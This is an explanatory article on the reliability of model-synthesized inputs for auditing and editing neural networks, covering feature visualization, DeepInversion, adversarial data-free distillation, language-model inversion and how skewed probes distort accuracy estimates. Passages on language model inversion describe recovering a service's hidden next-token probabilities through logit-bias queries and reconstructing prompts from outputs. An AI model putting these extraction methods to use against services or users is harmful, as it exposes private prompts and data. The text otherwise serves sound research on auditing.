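# Can Model-Synthesized Inputs Be Trusted for Auditing or Editing What a Network Knows?

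## What are model-synthesized inputs, and how are they made?

A model-synthesized input is an image, text or other input produced from a neural network's weights, activations or outputs instead of collected from the world. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The activations are the intermediate values it computes along the way. Researchers use model-synthesized inputs to test networks, to copy them into smaller ones and to change what they do.

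People usually synthesize inputs from a model because they lack better data. For example, an auditor may have to report on a network that classifies medical scans. The developer has handed over the weights, so the auditor can run the network on any image, but the hospitals have kept the scans used to train it. The auditor can still use the weights to construct images that produce a strong response, and test the network with those. However, these images depend on the network being tested, including any flaws it has.

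### What a network knows, and why its data may be missing

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposes that a network's knowledge is "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", a more abstract view than identifying knowledge with the weights, as people tend to do. On that view, what a network knows is how it behaves over a range of inputs. A classifier may name dogs correctly in sharp daylight photographs and fail on blurred ones, so whether it "knows dogs" depends on which photographs the speaker has in mind.

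Auditing here means giving a network inputs and recording its outputs to establish what it does. Each of these inputs is a probe, and the coverage of a set of probes is the share of the real inputs, or of the network's behaviours, that the set represents. Editing means changing the weights so that one behaviour changes and the rest stay the same, for instance so that a language model no longer reproduces somebody's home address. An editor needs some inputs to specify what should change and others to specify what should not. The target network is the network being audited or edited.

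Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, give the four reasons of privacy, property, size and transience for why developers release networks without their data. Facebook trained its DeepFace network on four million confidential user images. Google regards the internal datasets behind its translation system as intellectual property. The image collection JFT-300 holds 300 million images in more than 18,000 classes, which makes it hard to share. And a network that learned by acting in an environment may still exist after the environment is gone. Micaelli and Storkey observe that unpublished data, such as medical images of various diseases, also tend to be hard to imitate, which limits how much collecting similar data can help.

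Language models are now routinely released without their training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as open-weights but not open-data. Anyone can download Llama 3 or DeepSeek-R1, but Meta has not disclosed the data behind Llama 3's instruction tuning, and outsiders can only speculate about what turned DeepSeek's base model into R1. An editor handling a privacy complaint may also lack the data. *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law may restrict access to the records the editor is supposed to remove.

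*Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls the fully data-free setting impractical for model compression, because anyone compressing a large model usually has some images for validating it and could use a few of them for the compression too. This objection is fair for developers working on their own models. It applies less to an outsider who has only a downloaded model, though even an outsider can often find a handful of real inputs.

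### Teacher and student

Many techniques for synthesizing inputs come from distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and needs less compute to run. In distillation, the target network is the teacher.

A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and a final step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

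$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, making the small ones large enough to learn from. Hinton and colleagues argued that much of the knowledge is in those small values. For example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A student that matches all the probabilities learns such similarities along with the correct answers.

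The standard measure of how far the student's probabilities $s$ are from the teacher's probabilities $t$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, s) = \sum_i t_i \log \frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

It is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they separate. If the teacher assigns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and the student assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, write the whole task as a search for the student weights $W_S$ that minimize the sum of these divergences over a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$:

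$$\min_{W_S} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x),\, p_S(x)\big)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the outputs of the teacher and student. The loss uses the teacher's outputs in place of correct labels, but it still requires inputs, and it measures how well the student matches the teacher only on those inputs.

An experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows what can happen when $\mathcal{X}$ is incomplete. They distilled a network that reads handwritten digits, using real images but leaving out every 3. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these errors occurred because the student's bias for the class "3", a constant added to that class's score, was much too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student recognized 98.6% of the threes, although it had never seen one in training. With only 7s and 8s in the set, the error rate was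 47.3%, and a similar correction reduced it to 13.2%. So a badly unrepresentative set of inputs can transfer a surprising amount of knowledge about what it leaves out, but also cause a large systematic error. However, Hinton and colleagues chose the size of the correction using the test set, which contained real threes. Someone without real threes would not have known how much to raise the bias, and might not have noticed the problem.

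Data-free distillation keeps the loss and replaces the real set $\mathcal{X}$ with a synthesized one. The question is then how to fill it.

### Activation maximization and DeepDream

The oldest approach reverses the roles of training. In training, the images stay fixed while an algorithm adjusts the weights. In activation maximization the weights stay fixed while an algorithm adjusts the image, so that one chosen unit of the network responds as strongly as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others and state it as follows, with $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit on image $x$:

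$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, a(x)$$

The computation starts from an image of random noise. It works out the gradient, that is, how much a small change in each pixel would raise the activation, and moves every pixel a little way in the direction that helps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Activation maximization repeats gradient ascent on the input, with the network's weights frozen, until the activation passes a threshold or a set number of steps is complete. The procedure has hardly changed over time. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes it this way and leaves the step size and stopping rule to the user.

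The chosen unit may be a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image), a whole layer or an output class. The resulting picture is called a feature visualization. For an output class, one can maximize either the logit or the probability after the softmax. The easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the scores of all the other classes. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports better pictures from maximizing the logit. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image made to raise the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the logit for "impala", sometimes by more, because the two antelopes look alike.

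Without added constraints, the procedure produces unrecognizable images. When Nguyen and colleagues maximized the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier, they obtained fine-grained noise that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper but no person would. Nobody fully understands why these patterns form. *Feature Visualization* attributes them partly to layers that skip pixels as they scan an image. These layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the procedure copies into the picture.

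The remedy is an image prior, a term $R(x)$ that penalizes images for departing from what photographs generally look like:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

Researchers have tried many versions of $R$. One penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels (the "total variation"), and another penalizes extremely bright or dark pixels. Some methods blur the image slightly at each step, or shift and rotate it at random so that only patterns that survive the movement can build up. The strongest priors come from a second network trained to generate realistic images, which restricts the search to images that network can produce.

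A stronger prior makes the picture look more natural but makes it harder to tell where its features came from. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that, with a learned prior, it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the target network and which from the prior. For example, an auditor who sees a well-formed dog's head cannot tell from the picture alone whether the target network responds to whole heads or only to fur and eyes, which the generator always arranges into a head.

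DeepDream, the best-known method in this family, is famous for turning clouds into birds. In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described how to start with random noise and adjust it towards the class "banana" until a recognizable banana appeared, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated. When they did the same for "dumbbell", the images contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

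The arm in the dumbbell images is a small example of skew, a systematic difference between synthesized inputs and the real inputs they stand for, caused by the network or the synthesis method. Whether skew does harm depends on what the auditor wants to know. The arm is a useful finding if the auditor is studying what the network associates with dumbbells, and Mordvintsev and colleagues recommended the technique for catching this kind of training error. But a test set of a thousand such images is of little use for learning how the network classifies dumbbells on a shop rack, and generating more the same way will not help.

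Activation maximization also reveals little about the variety of inputs that excite a unit. Searching a real dataset turns up weak, middling and strong examples, whereas optimization generally returns one extreme example. Nguyen and colleagues report that restarting from different noise often produces much the same image. Researchers have added terms to the objective that force the images to differ, but they must then choose how to measure the difference and how much to require. *Feature Visualization* found that these terms can also introduce unrelated objects, such as stray eyes.

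### DeepInversion

Yin and colleagues wanted synthesized images good enough to train a student on, and DeepDream images were not. Their method, DeepInversion, is a form of inversion, which means searching for, or decoding, an input that would give a chosen output or internal state. It starts from noise $\hat{x}$ and a target label $y$, and minimizes a sum of three terms:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; \mathcal{L}(\hat{x}, y) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{prior}}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_f\, \mathcal{R}_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x})$$

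The first term is an ordinary classification loss, which is small when the teacher assigns the image to class $y$. The second is a DeepDream-style image prior that penalizes total variation and extreme pixel values. The third term, weighted by $\alpha_f$, is new and relies on batch normalization, a component of most image classifiers.

A batch-normalization layer keeps activations on a steady scale during training. For each channel it takes the mean and the variance over the current batch of images, and uses them to centre and rescale the values. It also keeps a running average of these means and variances, because the finished network needs them when it processes a single image with no batch around it. They therefore stay in the file of weights that the developer releases. DeepInversion compares them, layer by layer, with the same statistics for a batch of synthesized images:

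$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x}) = \sum_l \big\| \mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l^{\text{BN}} \big\|_2 + \sum_l \big\| \sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \sigma_l^{2,\,\text{BN}} \big\|_2$$

In this formula, $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})$ are the mean and variance that the synthesized batch produces at layer $l$, and the symbols marked BN are the stored values. The feature term constrains the activations at every depth, from edges and textures to parts of objects, whereas an image prior constrains only the pixels. The resulting images look far more like photographs, and student networks learn far more from them than from DeepDream images.

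The stored means and variances summarize the real training data. Yin and colleagues write that batch-normalization layers "store the history of previously seen data". A "data-free" method is therefore given no images, but it still gets some information about them from the network's weights. This helps an auditor because it ties the synthesized images to real data as well as to the network's outputs.

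However, this summary holds only a mean and a variance per channel, pooled over all classes. A class that supplied one training image in a hundred contributes about a hundredth of each average, so images that misrepresent it would hardly affect the comparison. The comparison also covers a batch as a whole, and a batch can have the right mean and variance even when all its images are peculiar, if their peculiarities cancel out. Finally, the method assumes that activations follow a bell curve, which mean and variance describe completely. Where they don't, the rest of the distribution's shape is lost.

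For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Yin and colleagues made images in batches of 256, with 2,000 gradient updates per batch. They used a grid search to find the relative weights of the terms that gave the highest student accuracy, presumably on real CIFAR-10 images. An auditor with no labelled images could not repeat that step. Micaelli and Storkey instead set their parameters roughly in one experiment and kept them for all the others, reasoning that a method for people without data should not assume they have validation data.

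DeepInversion by itself can produce many images that resemble each other. An extension, Adaptive DeepInversion, adds a fourth term that depends on a student in training:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{compete}}(\hat{x}) = 1 - \mathrm{JS}\big(p_T(\hat{x}),\, p_S(\hat{x})\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that measures how far the two output lists are from their average. The term is small when teacher and student disagree. Since the classification loss still favours images that the teacher labels $y$, the procedure tends towards images that the teacher assigns to that class and the student does not, and so towards material the student has yet to learn.

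### Adversarial generation

Adversarial methods make that disagreement the entire objective. In place of optimizing each image separately, they train a third network, the generator $G$, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The student $S$ learns to match the teacher $T$ on the generator's images, and the generator learns to produce images on which the student fails to match:

$$\min_S\, \max_G\; \mathbb{E}_z \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big( T(G(z)) \,\|\, S(G(z)) \big) \Big]$$

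In Micaelli and Storkey's version, each round begins with a batch of random numbers. The generator takes one gradient step to increase the divergence between student and teacher, then the student takes ten steps to reduce it on the resulting images. The student takes more steps because once it matches the teacher on one batch, the generator has to produce different images. In a toy version with three classes on a plane, the synthesized points lay mostly along the teacher's decision boundaries, the lines where the predicted class changes, because a half-trained student is most likely to be wrong there.

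*Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019) set up a similar game but measured the average absolute difference between the two networks' outputs. The gradient of this measure does not fade as the student's outputs approach the teacher's, whereas the gradient of the KL divergence does, and the generator then stops learning. Fang and colleagues justified the method by arguing that if the generator always finds inputs on which the networks differ more than average, the difference on its images is an upper bound on the average difference over the whole input space, so reducing the first reduces the second.

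The argument is sound but limited, because the input space contains every possible arrangement of pixels. Nearly all of these look like static, and real photographs are a tiny fraction of them, so a low average difference across the whole space guarantees little about real photographs. If the generator always found the input with the largest difference, and that difference was small, the difference on real images would have to be small too. A finite generator trained for a few hundred passes can't guarantee that it finds that input.

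Micaelli and Storkey considered the related worry that the generator would mostly produce pure noise, for which the teacher's outputs are meaningless. They found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 put most uniform noise into the same class, which suggests that regions of noise contain few decision boundaries and so little disagreement for the generator to exploit. Their generated images began as coarse textures, and after about a tenth of the training run most had become high-frequency patterns with little meaning to a human viewer.

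Some generators fall between the two approaches. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer*, sort the field into noise optimization (which includes DeepInversion), adversarial exploration and generative reconstruction, which trains a generator to produce images that the teacher classifies with great confidence. Fang and colleagues objected to fixed criteria of this sort because a classifier reduces an image to a few numbers and discards most of the information. *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* criticizes generator methods in general for using the teacher to judge whether an image is realistic, when the teacher only learned to tell classes apart. That may be part of why quality varies so much between classes. When Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, sampled a generator midway through its training, the images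 for "bird" and "frog" were fairly clear, while those for weaker classes were abstract noise.

All of these methods compute gradients through the target network, which requires its weights, so an auditor who can only send queries can't use them. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) uses only the teacher's logits, without a generator or access to the weights. The "ZO" stands for zeroth-order optimization, which estimates gradients by comparing outputs at nearby inputs instead of calculating them through the network.

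### Language models

None of this transfers directly to text, because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), looks each one up in a table and works with the list of numbers it finds there. Morris and colleagues identify this lookup as the obstacle, because no gradient passes through it and so the input can't be adjusted in small steps. Most language models also lack the batch-normalization layers that DeepInversion depends on, and the normalization they typically use keeps no running record of the training data.

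*Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020) trained a text generator against a teacher model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. The basic generator could only repeat frequent tokens. With some preliminary training and an extra loss term, it produced more varied text. This text was still nonsense, but a student model learned more from it.

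The simpler method is to let the target model write the inputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) therefore defines a language model as a distribution over strings. To sample from it, one draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. This produces unlimited fluent text with little compute, though the text may contain passages of the training data word for word.

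Sampling draws from the model's distribution, which is not the same as the distribution of text in the world. The textbook notes that the latter is unknown. In a small example from the same book, a model can produce only strings of the letter *a*, and gives a string of $n$ letters the probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. Half of all samples are then empty, and a string of exactly ten letters turns up about once in 2,048 draws. An auditor who took a hundred samples would probably never see a ten-letter string, even though the model can handle one. Sampling shows what a model readily produces, and finding out what else it can do requires prompts that somebody chose.

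The other approach is to train a second model, an inverter, that turns the target model's outputs back into text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first checked whether the outputs hold enough information for this. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the next-token probabilities later in the text with and without the swap. The swap could become undetectable by KL divergence, but differences remained when they compared the probabilities bit by bit. KL divergence depends mostly on the most likely tokens, while information about earlier words remains in the probabilities of the thousands of unlikely ones.

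To train the inverter, Morris and colleagues took many texts and recorded the probability that the target model, Llama-2, gave to each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as the next one. They split each text's list of probabilities into 42 pieces, converted each piece into the format that an existing text model accepts in place of a word, and trained that model to write out the original text. Given a new list, the trained model writes a text that could have produced it, often close to the original and sometimes identical. The method does not need the target model's weights. If a service reveals only the top token but lets users raise any token's score, they can still recover the probabilities. Users find the smallest increase that puts a given token on top, which gives the gap between its score and the leader's, and repeat this for the entire vocabulary.

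Later methods extract more from the outputs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) shows that the lists of probabilities can be compressed without loss, and uses the lists from several successive tokens. *PTP* (2026) reconstructs the prompt in reverse, from its last token to its first. It defines the task as finding a prompt in the preimage of the response, meaning any prompt that would lead the model to give that response. Several prompts may qualify, not only the one somebody actually typed.

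An inverter is also trained on real data of its own. The Llama-2 inverter was trained on 2.33 million instructions collected from public sources. Its output therefore reflects both the information in the target's probabilities and what instructions usually look like, and the two are as hard to separate as a feature visualization and its learned prior.

Zhou and colleagues use an inverter to try to remove personal details that a target model has memorized, without having the records. They train the inverter on texts and the target model's probabilities for them. Then they fill the slots in sentence templates with random names and numbers from a public pool, run the target model on the results, and use the inverter to decode its probabilities into new passages. They hope these "pseudo-samples" are close enough to the memorized records that unlearning the pseudo-samples also removes the records.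 The procedure never reads the records, but the templates come from the same collection of personal data that trained the target. An outsider wouldn't normally have these templates, so the "data-free" in the paper's title is somewhat overstated.

Morris and colleagues faced the same obstacle with gradients, so they gave up on synthesis and searched through real text. Given a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they look for public documents that, used as training examples, would push the base model's weights towards the fine-tuned model's. Because the documents are real, unnatural text is no longer a problem. But the choice of documents still depends on the target's weights, and in classification tasks the labels also come from the target.

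### Two meanings of trust

Trusting a set of synthesized probes can mean believing that they resemble real inputs, or that conclusions drawn from them hold for real inputs. In their survey, Liu and colleagues use terms that roughly match this distinction. They call synthesized samples "data impressions" if they look similar to the original images and have the same set of labels, and "alternative data" if they can replace the originals in distillation, whatever they look like.

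Probes can support a conclusion without resembling the training data. The images that Fang and colleagues generated are unrecognizable to people, yet a CIFAR-10 student trained on them came within a percentage point of the accuracy of one trained on the original photographs. Micaelli and Storkey say they want images that are useful for training, whether or not they look like the training data. But the conclusion here is only that the student will agree with the teacher on real photographs. An auditor could not use the same images to measure how often the teacher is wrong about real photographs, because an unrecognizable image has no correct label to compare with the teacher's answer.

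The opposite failure, in which synthesized inputs look realistic but cover too little of what a unit responds to, is easier to miss because inspecting single images would not reveal it. Inputs that resemble the original data can't necessarily replace it in an audit, though the survey seems to assume they can when it treats data impressions as one kind of alternative data. For example, Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit in CaffeNet that responds to both human and lion faces. If an auditor synthesized fifty lifelike portraits of people, each of which activated the unit strongly, and reported that the unit detects only human faces, the report would be wrong.

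Whether an inverted prompt is good evidence can depend on the question it is used to answer. A prompt that makes a model give a certain response is sound evidence about what triggers that response, even if nobody ever typed it, but it may be worthless as evidence of what a user typed or what a training document contained.

The two kinds of trust also need different checks. Researchers can check resemblance by comparing the probes with a sample of real inputs. To check the conclusions, they need to know what real inputs would have shown, which usually requires an experiment where they have the real data but withhold it from one of two runs. For example, Zhou and colleagues run the same unlearning procedure once with the true personal records and once with the pseudo-samples, and treat the difference in results as the loss caused by the substitution.

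## How do a network's skews distort the inputs and the scores?

The result of an audit is usually an average. The auditor runs the target network on a set of probes, gives each output a score $s(x)$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and reports the mean. The auditor wants the mean over $P$, the distribution of inputs that the network receives in use:

$$A_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[s(x)]$$

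Model-synthesized probes come from another distribution, $Q$, which depends on the network and on the synthesis method. They give

$$A_Q = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[s(x)]$$

which can be far from $A_P$. Generating more probes reduces only the random error. With 10,000 probes, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points as an estimate of $A_Q$, but it may still be many points away from $A_P$.

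Any unrepresentative sample has this problem, but synthesized probes add another because $Q$ changes with the network. If each network's probes come from its own weights, a difference in scores may be due to the networks or to the probes. An auditor who uses the same photographs for both networks, even badly chosen ones, at least gives them the same test. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) describes a case where the domain of the synthesized images depends on the teacher. A non-transferable teacher is one its developers trained to fail outside a chosen domain of images. With such a teacher, the batch-normalization and adversarial terms together push the generator out of that domain. This shift does not occur with an ordinary teacher trained on the same domain.

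To see where the error comes from, sort the inputs into kinds, numbered $k$. Let $p_k$ be the share of kind $k$ in real use and $q_k$ its share among the probes. Let $a_k$ be the network's accuracy on real inputs of that kind, and $b_k$ its accuracy on synthesized ones. Finally, let $c_k$ be the accuracy that the auditor records, which differs from $b_k$ if the answer key is wrong. Then the error in the recorded average is

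$$\sum_k q_k c_k - A_P = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,a_k + \sum_k q_k\,(b_k - a_k) + \sum_k q_k\,(c_k - b_k)$$

Four distortions contribute to it:

- Wrong proportions: the probes include every kind of input, but $q_k$ differs from $p_k$.
- Missing regions: $q_k$ is zero for a kind of input that does occur in use.
- Inputs more extreme than real ones: the probes of a given kind are, for example, easier than real inputs of that kind, so $b_k$ differs from $a_k$.
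- Circular labels: the network supplies both the question and the answer, so $c_k$ differs from $b_k$.

The terms can have opposite signs, so a synthesized test may also produce the right average by luck.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

| Kind of input | Share of real use | Accuracy | Share of probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 95% | 85% |
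| Rare | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| Unusual | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The network's true accuracy is 0.60 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.10 × 10% = 76%. The probes give an estimate of 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 60%, or about 90%. That estimate is 14 points too high, even if every probe is realistic and correctly labeled.

If the auditor knows the real shares, reweighting can correct the proportions. The general rule is to multiply each score by the ratio of the two probabilities of that input:

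$$A_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\, s(x)\right]$$

Here each common probe gets a weight of 60/85, or about 0.71, and each rare probe gets a weight of 2. However, the rule holds only if $Q(x)$ is above zero wherever $P(x)$ is. The unusual inputs don't meet this condition, because their ratio would be 10/0 and they have no score to multiply. The common and rare inputs contribute 57 and 18 points, and the unusual ones contribute an unknown amount between 0 and 10, so the auditor can conclude only that accuracy is between 75% and 85%.

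Rescaling the shares of the two visible kinds to add up to 100% can hide this problem. The resulting estimate of 83% looks corrected, but it is right only if the network does as well on unusual inputs as on the others. Having very few unusual probes is not much better. If one probe in a thousand were unusual, it would get a weight of 100, and its answer would move the estimate by 10 points.

Even the range from 75% to 85% depends on the probes being as hard as real inputs. Suppose the rare probes are easier, and the network scores 80% on them instead of 60%. The same calculation gives a range from 81% to 91%, which excludes the true value. With circular labels, the network might score 100% on every probe, and the range would be 90% to 100%. The auditor also needs a source for the real shares, such as usage logs or a sample of real inputs. If the sample had correct labels, the auditor could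 use it to correct the estimate directly.

### Wrong proportions in data-free distillation

Researchers in data-free distillation have compared synthesized images with the original training data, which they withheld from the student. In *De-confounded Data-free Knowledge Distillation for Handling Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined three sets of substitute images for CIFAR-10. A generator trained with DAFL produced the first set, and DeepInversion produced the second. DFND selected the third from a large unlabelled collection of real photographs, choosing those the teacher was most confident about.

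They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This metric passes both sets of images through a separate network, Inception, and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features in the real set ($r$) and the substitute set ($s$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_s\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_s)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID measures how far a set of images is from the original data, and identical sets have an FID of zero. The synthesized images had an FID of 357.45 for DAFL and 265.97 for DeepInversion. DFND uses real photographs selected by the teacher's confidence, and even these were far from the original data, with an FID of 176.24.

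FID combines several distortions in one number. A set of perfect photographs with too many frogs would score badly, and so would a balanced set of blurred ones. FID is also only a rough measure of how useful the images are for training a student. In the same study, ResNet-18 students of a ResNet-34 teacher reached 92.22%, 93.26% and 95.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the three methods. The FID scores put the methods in the same order, but the accuracies differ little given how far apart those scores are.

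Wang and colleagues measured class proportions by having the teacher label the substitute images and counting the labels. CIFAR-10 has the same number of photographs in each class, but the substitutes were unbalanced, which the researchers attribute to the teacher's bias toward some classes. If a teacher seldom reaches high confidence on some class, a method guided by its confidence will produce or select few images of that class. If the method also tries to balance the classes, the weak class tends to fill up with ambiguous images that the teacher assigns to it. An auditor would then find a full set of images labelled "cat", many of which don't clearly show anything.

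This imbalance can appear even when the user requests a fixed label for every image. In *CAE-DFKD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the synthesized CIFAR-100 images for which the teacher gave no class a probability above 0.1. These images had no clear content, and their share differed greatly from class to class. Lyu and colleagues found clear birds and frogs but abstract noise for weaker classes, and they also report that training makes the imbalance worse. Between the 30th and the 290th pass of training, the classes grew further apart in frequency content, meaning how much of an image is broad shapes and how much is fine detail. They attribute the problem to the teacher, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 also varies by class.

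Balancing the inputs across classes can repair some of the damage. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) reports an experiment that used random noise in place of images of handwritten digits. A student trained on the noise reached 81.62% accuracy on real digits. When the experimenters chose noise images so that the teacher classified about equal numbers of them as each of the ten digits, accuracy rose to 92.88%. This removed more than half of the errors, even though none of the inputs looked like digits.

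Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Small Scale Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, build the balancing into the synthesis. They found that earlier methods produced unbalanced classes on CIFAR-100 and mostly images that the teacher classified easily. Their method gives each image a weight in the generator's classification loss:

$$\phi(x) = \big(1 - r(x)\big)\big(1 - p_T(x)\big)^{\gamma}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the share of stored images that the teacher puts in the same class as $x$, $p_T(x)$ is the teacher's confidence, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to confidence. If 40% of the stored images are frogs, the first factor is 0.6 for another frog, but 0.99 for an image from a class that makes up 1% of them. This pushes the generator toward rare classes and toward images that the teacher classifies with low confidence.

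Wang and colleagues instead leave the images as they are and compensate during the student's training. They cluster the teacher's outputs on the substitute images, then add a combination of the cluster centres, weighted partly by cluster size, to the student's predictions. For DeepInversion on CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student from 54.13% to 69.67% with one teacher, and from 61.32% to 74.59% with another. On CIFAR-10, the gains were about one percentage point or less.

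The study's control experiments suggest that these gains do not measure the harm done by the shift. The second CIFAR-100 student reached 72.81% with random cluster centres, which contain no information about the shift, so most of its improvement must have another source. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 91.84% with random centres, below the 93.26% it reached with no correction. There is good evidence that class proportions shift, but these experiments do not establish how much of the lost accuracy the shift explains.

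All of these repairs also count classes by the teacher's own labels, which is enough to balance the classes the teacher predicts. An auditor who wanted to know the proportions of actual cats and dogs would need labels from another source.

### Missing regions and easy inputs

The part of the real distribution most likely to be missing is the part where the network does badly. *Hard Sample Matters a Lot in Zero-Shot Quantization* presents evidence for this from quantization, which compresses a network by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The compressed network loses accuracy and needs further training to recover, and in the zero-shot version that training uses synthesized images. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) define the difficulty of an image $x$ with label $y$ as

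$$d(x) = 1 - p_y(x)$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the label. They drew 10,000 images each from synthesized and real sets, and found that the synthesized sets severely lacked difficult images. Networks fine-tuned on those sets fitted them easily, then did worse on difficult real images than networks fine-tuned on real data.

A synthesis objective like DeepInversion's would be expected to favor easy images, since raising the network's confidence in the chosen label makes an image less difficult. Li and colleagues changed the objective to give difficult images more weight, and made the images harder again during fine-tuning. These changes, together with a term that aligned the internal features of the two networks, raised the accuracy of a 3-bit network on CIFAR-100 to 55.67%. The best earlier method they list reached 48.64%, and fine-tuning on real images reached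 56.26%. So synthesized images can miss a region of the input space because of the objective, and a better objective can partly fill it.

However, difficulty here means that the network is unsure, and the network makes many important errors with confidence. For example, it might label photographs of wolves in snow as "dog" with 99% confidence. A search for images of the class "wolf" moves away from such photographs because the network gives them a low wolf score. A search for "dog" could arrive at one, but the test would record it as a correctly recognized dog.

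Synthesized images also differ from real ones in ways that have little to do with their class. *SynQ* (Kim, Kim and Kang, 2026) compared 256 real ImageNet photographs with 256 synthesized images. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, which correspond to smooth areas and gradual changes. The synthesized images were grainy, with much more high-frequency content. A filter that removes the finest detail made the two sets similar by this measure. The filter corrects one difference that the researchers knew about and could measure, and they needed real photographs to find it.

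### Circular labels

An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows both circular labels and unrealistically easy images. They synthesized ImageNet pictures from a ResNet-50 and gave them to that network and four others.

| Network | Accuracy on DeepInversion images | Accuracy on DeepDream images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
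| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |

ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.1% of real ImageNet photographs. It scores 100% here because the procedure adjusted each image until ResNet-50 gave the intended answer. This perfect score doesn't show that other networks can recognize the images, and in the DeepDream column they recognized few of them.

Yin and colleagues take the DeepInversion column as a sign that their images are not specific to the network that produced them, and the numbers support this. But ResNet-18 classifies 94.4% of these images correctly and only 69.8% of real photographs. An auditor who tested ResNet-18 on ResNet-50's images would avoid the circular labels but still overestimate its accuracy by almost 25 points, because the images are too easy.

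When the intended label and the network's answer disagree, it may be unclear which is wrong. Kim and colleagues note that above a difficulty of 0.5, the network often gives an answer other than the assigned label. Below 0.5 it never does, because the assigned label then has more than half the probability and must be the network's top choice. They treat the assigned labels of difficult images as unreliable and train on the original network's probabilities instead. That makes sense for compression, which aims to reproduce the original network, including its mistakes. In an audit, replacing the labels with the network's own probabilities would remove any remaining chance of finding the network wrong. A language model that writes or grades its own test has a similar advantage, known as self-bias.

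### Stereotypes in images from CLIP

The distortions described so far affect estimates of accuracy. Auditors also use synthesized inputs to look for associations that a network should not have, and the skew may then be what they are looking for. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) did this with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions. CLIP's image encoder $V$ and text encoder $T$ each output a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption similar, and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar. CLIP generates no pictures, so its associations are harder to see than those of an image generator.

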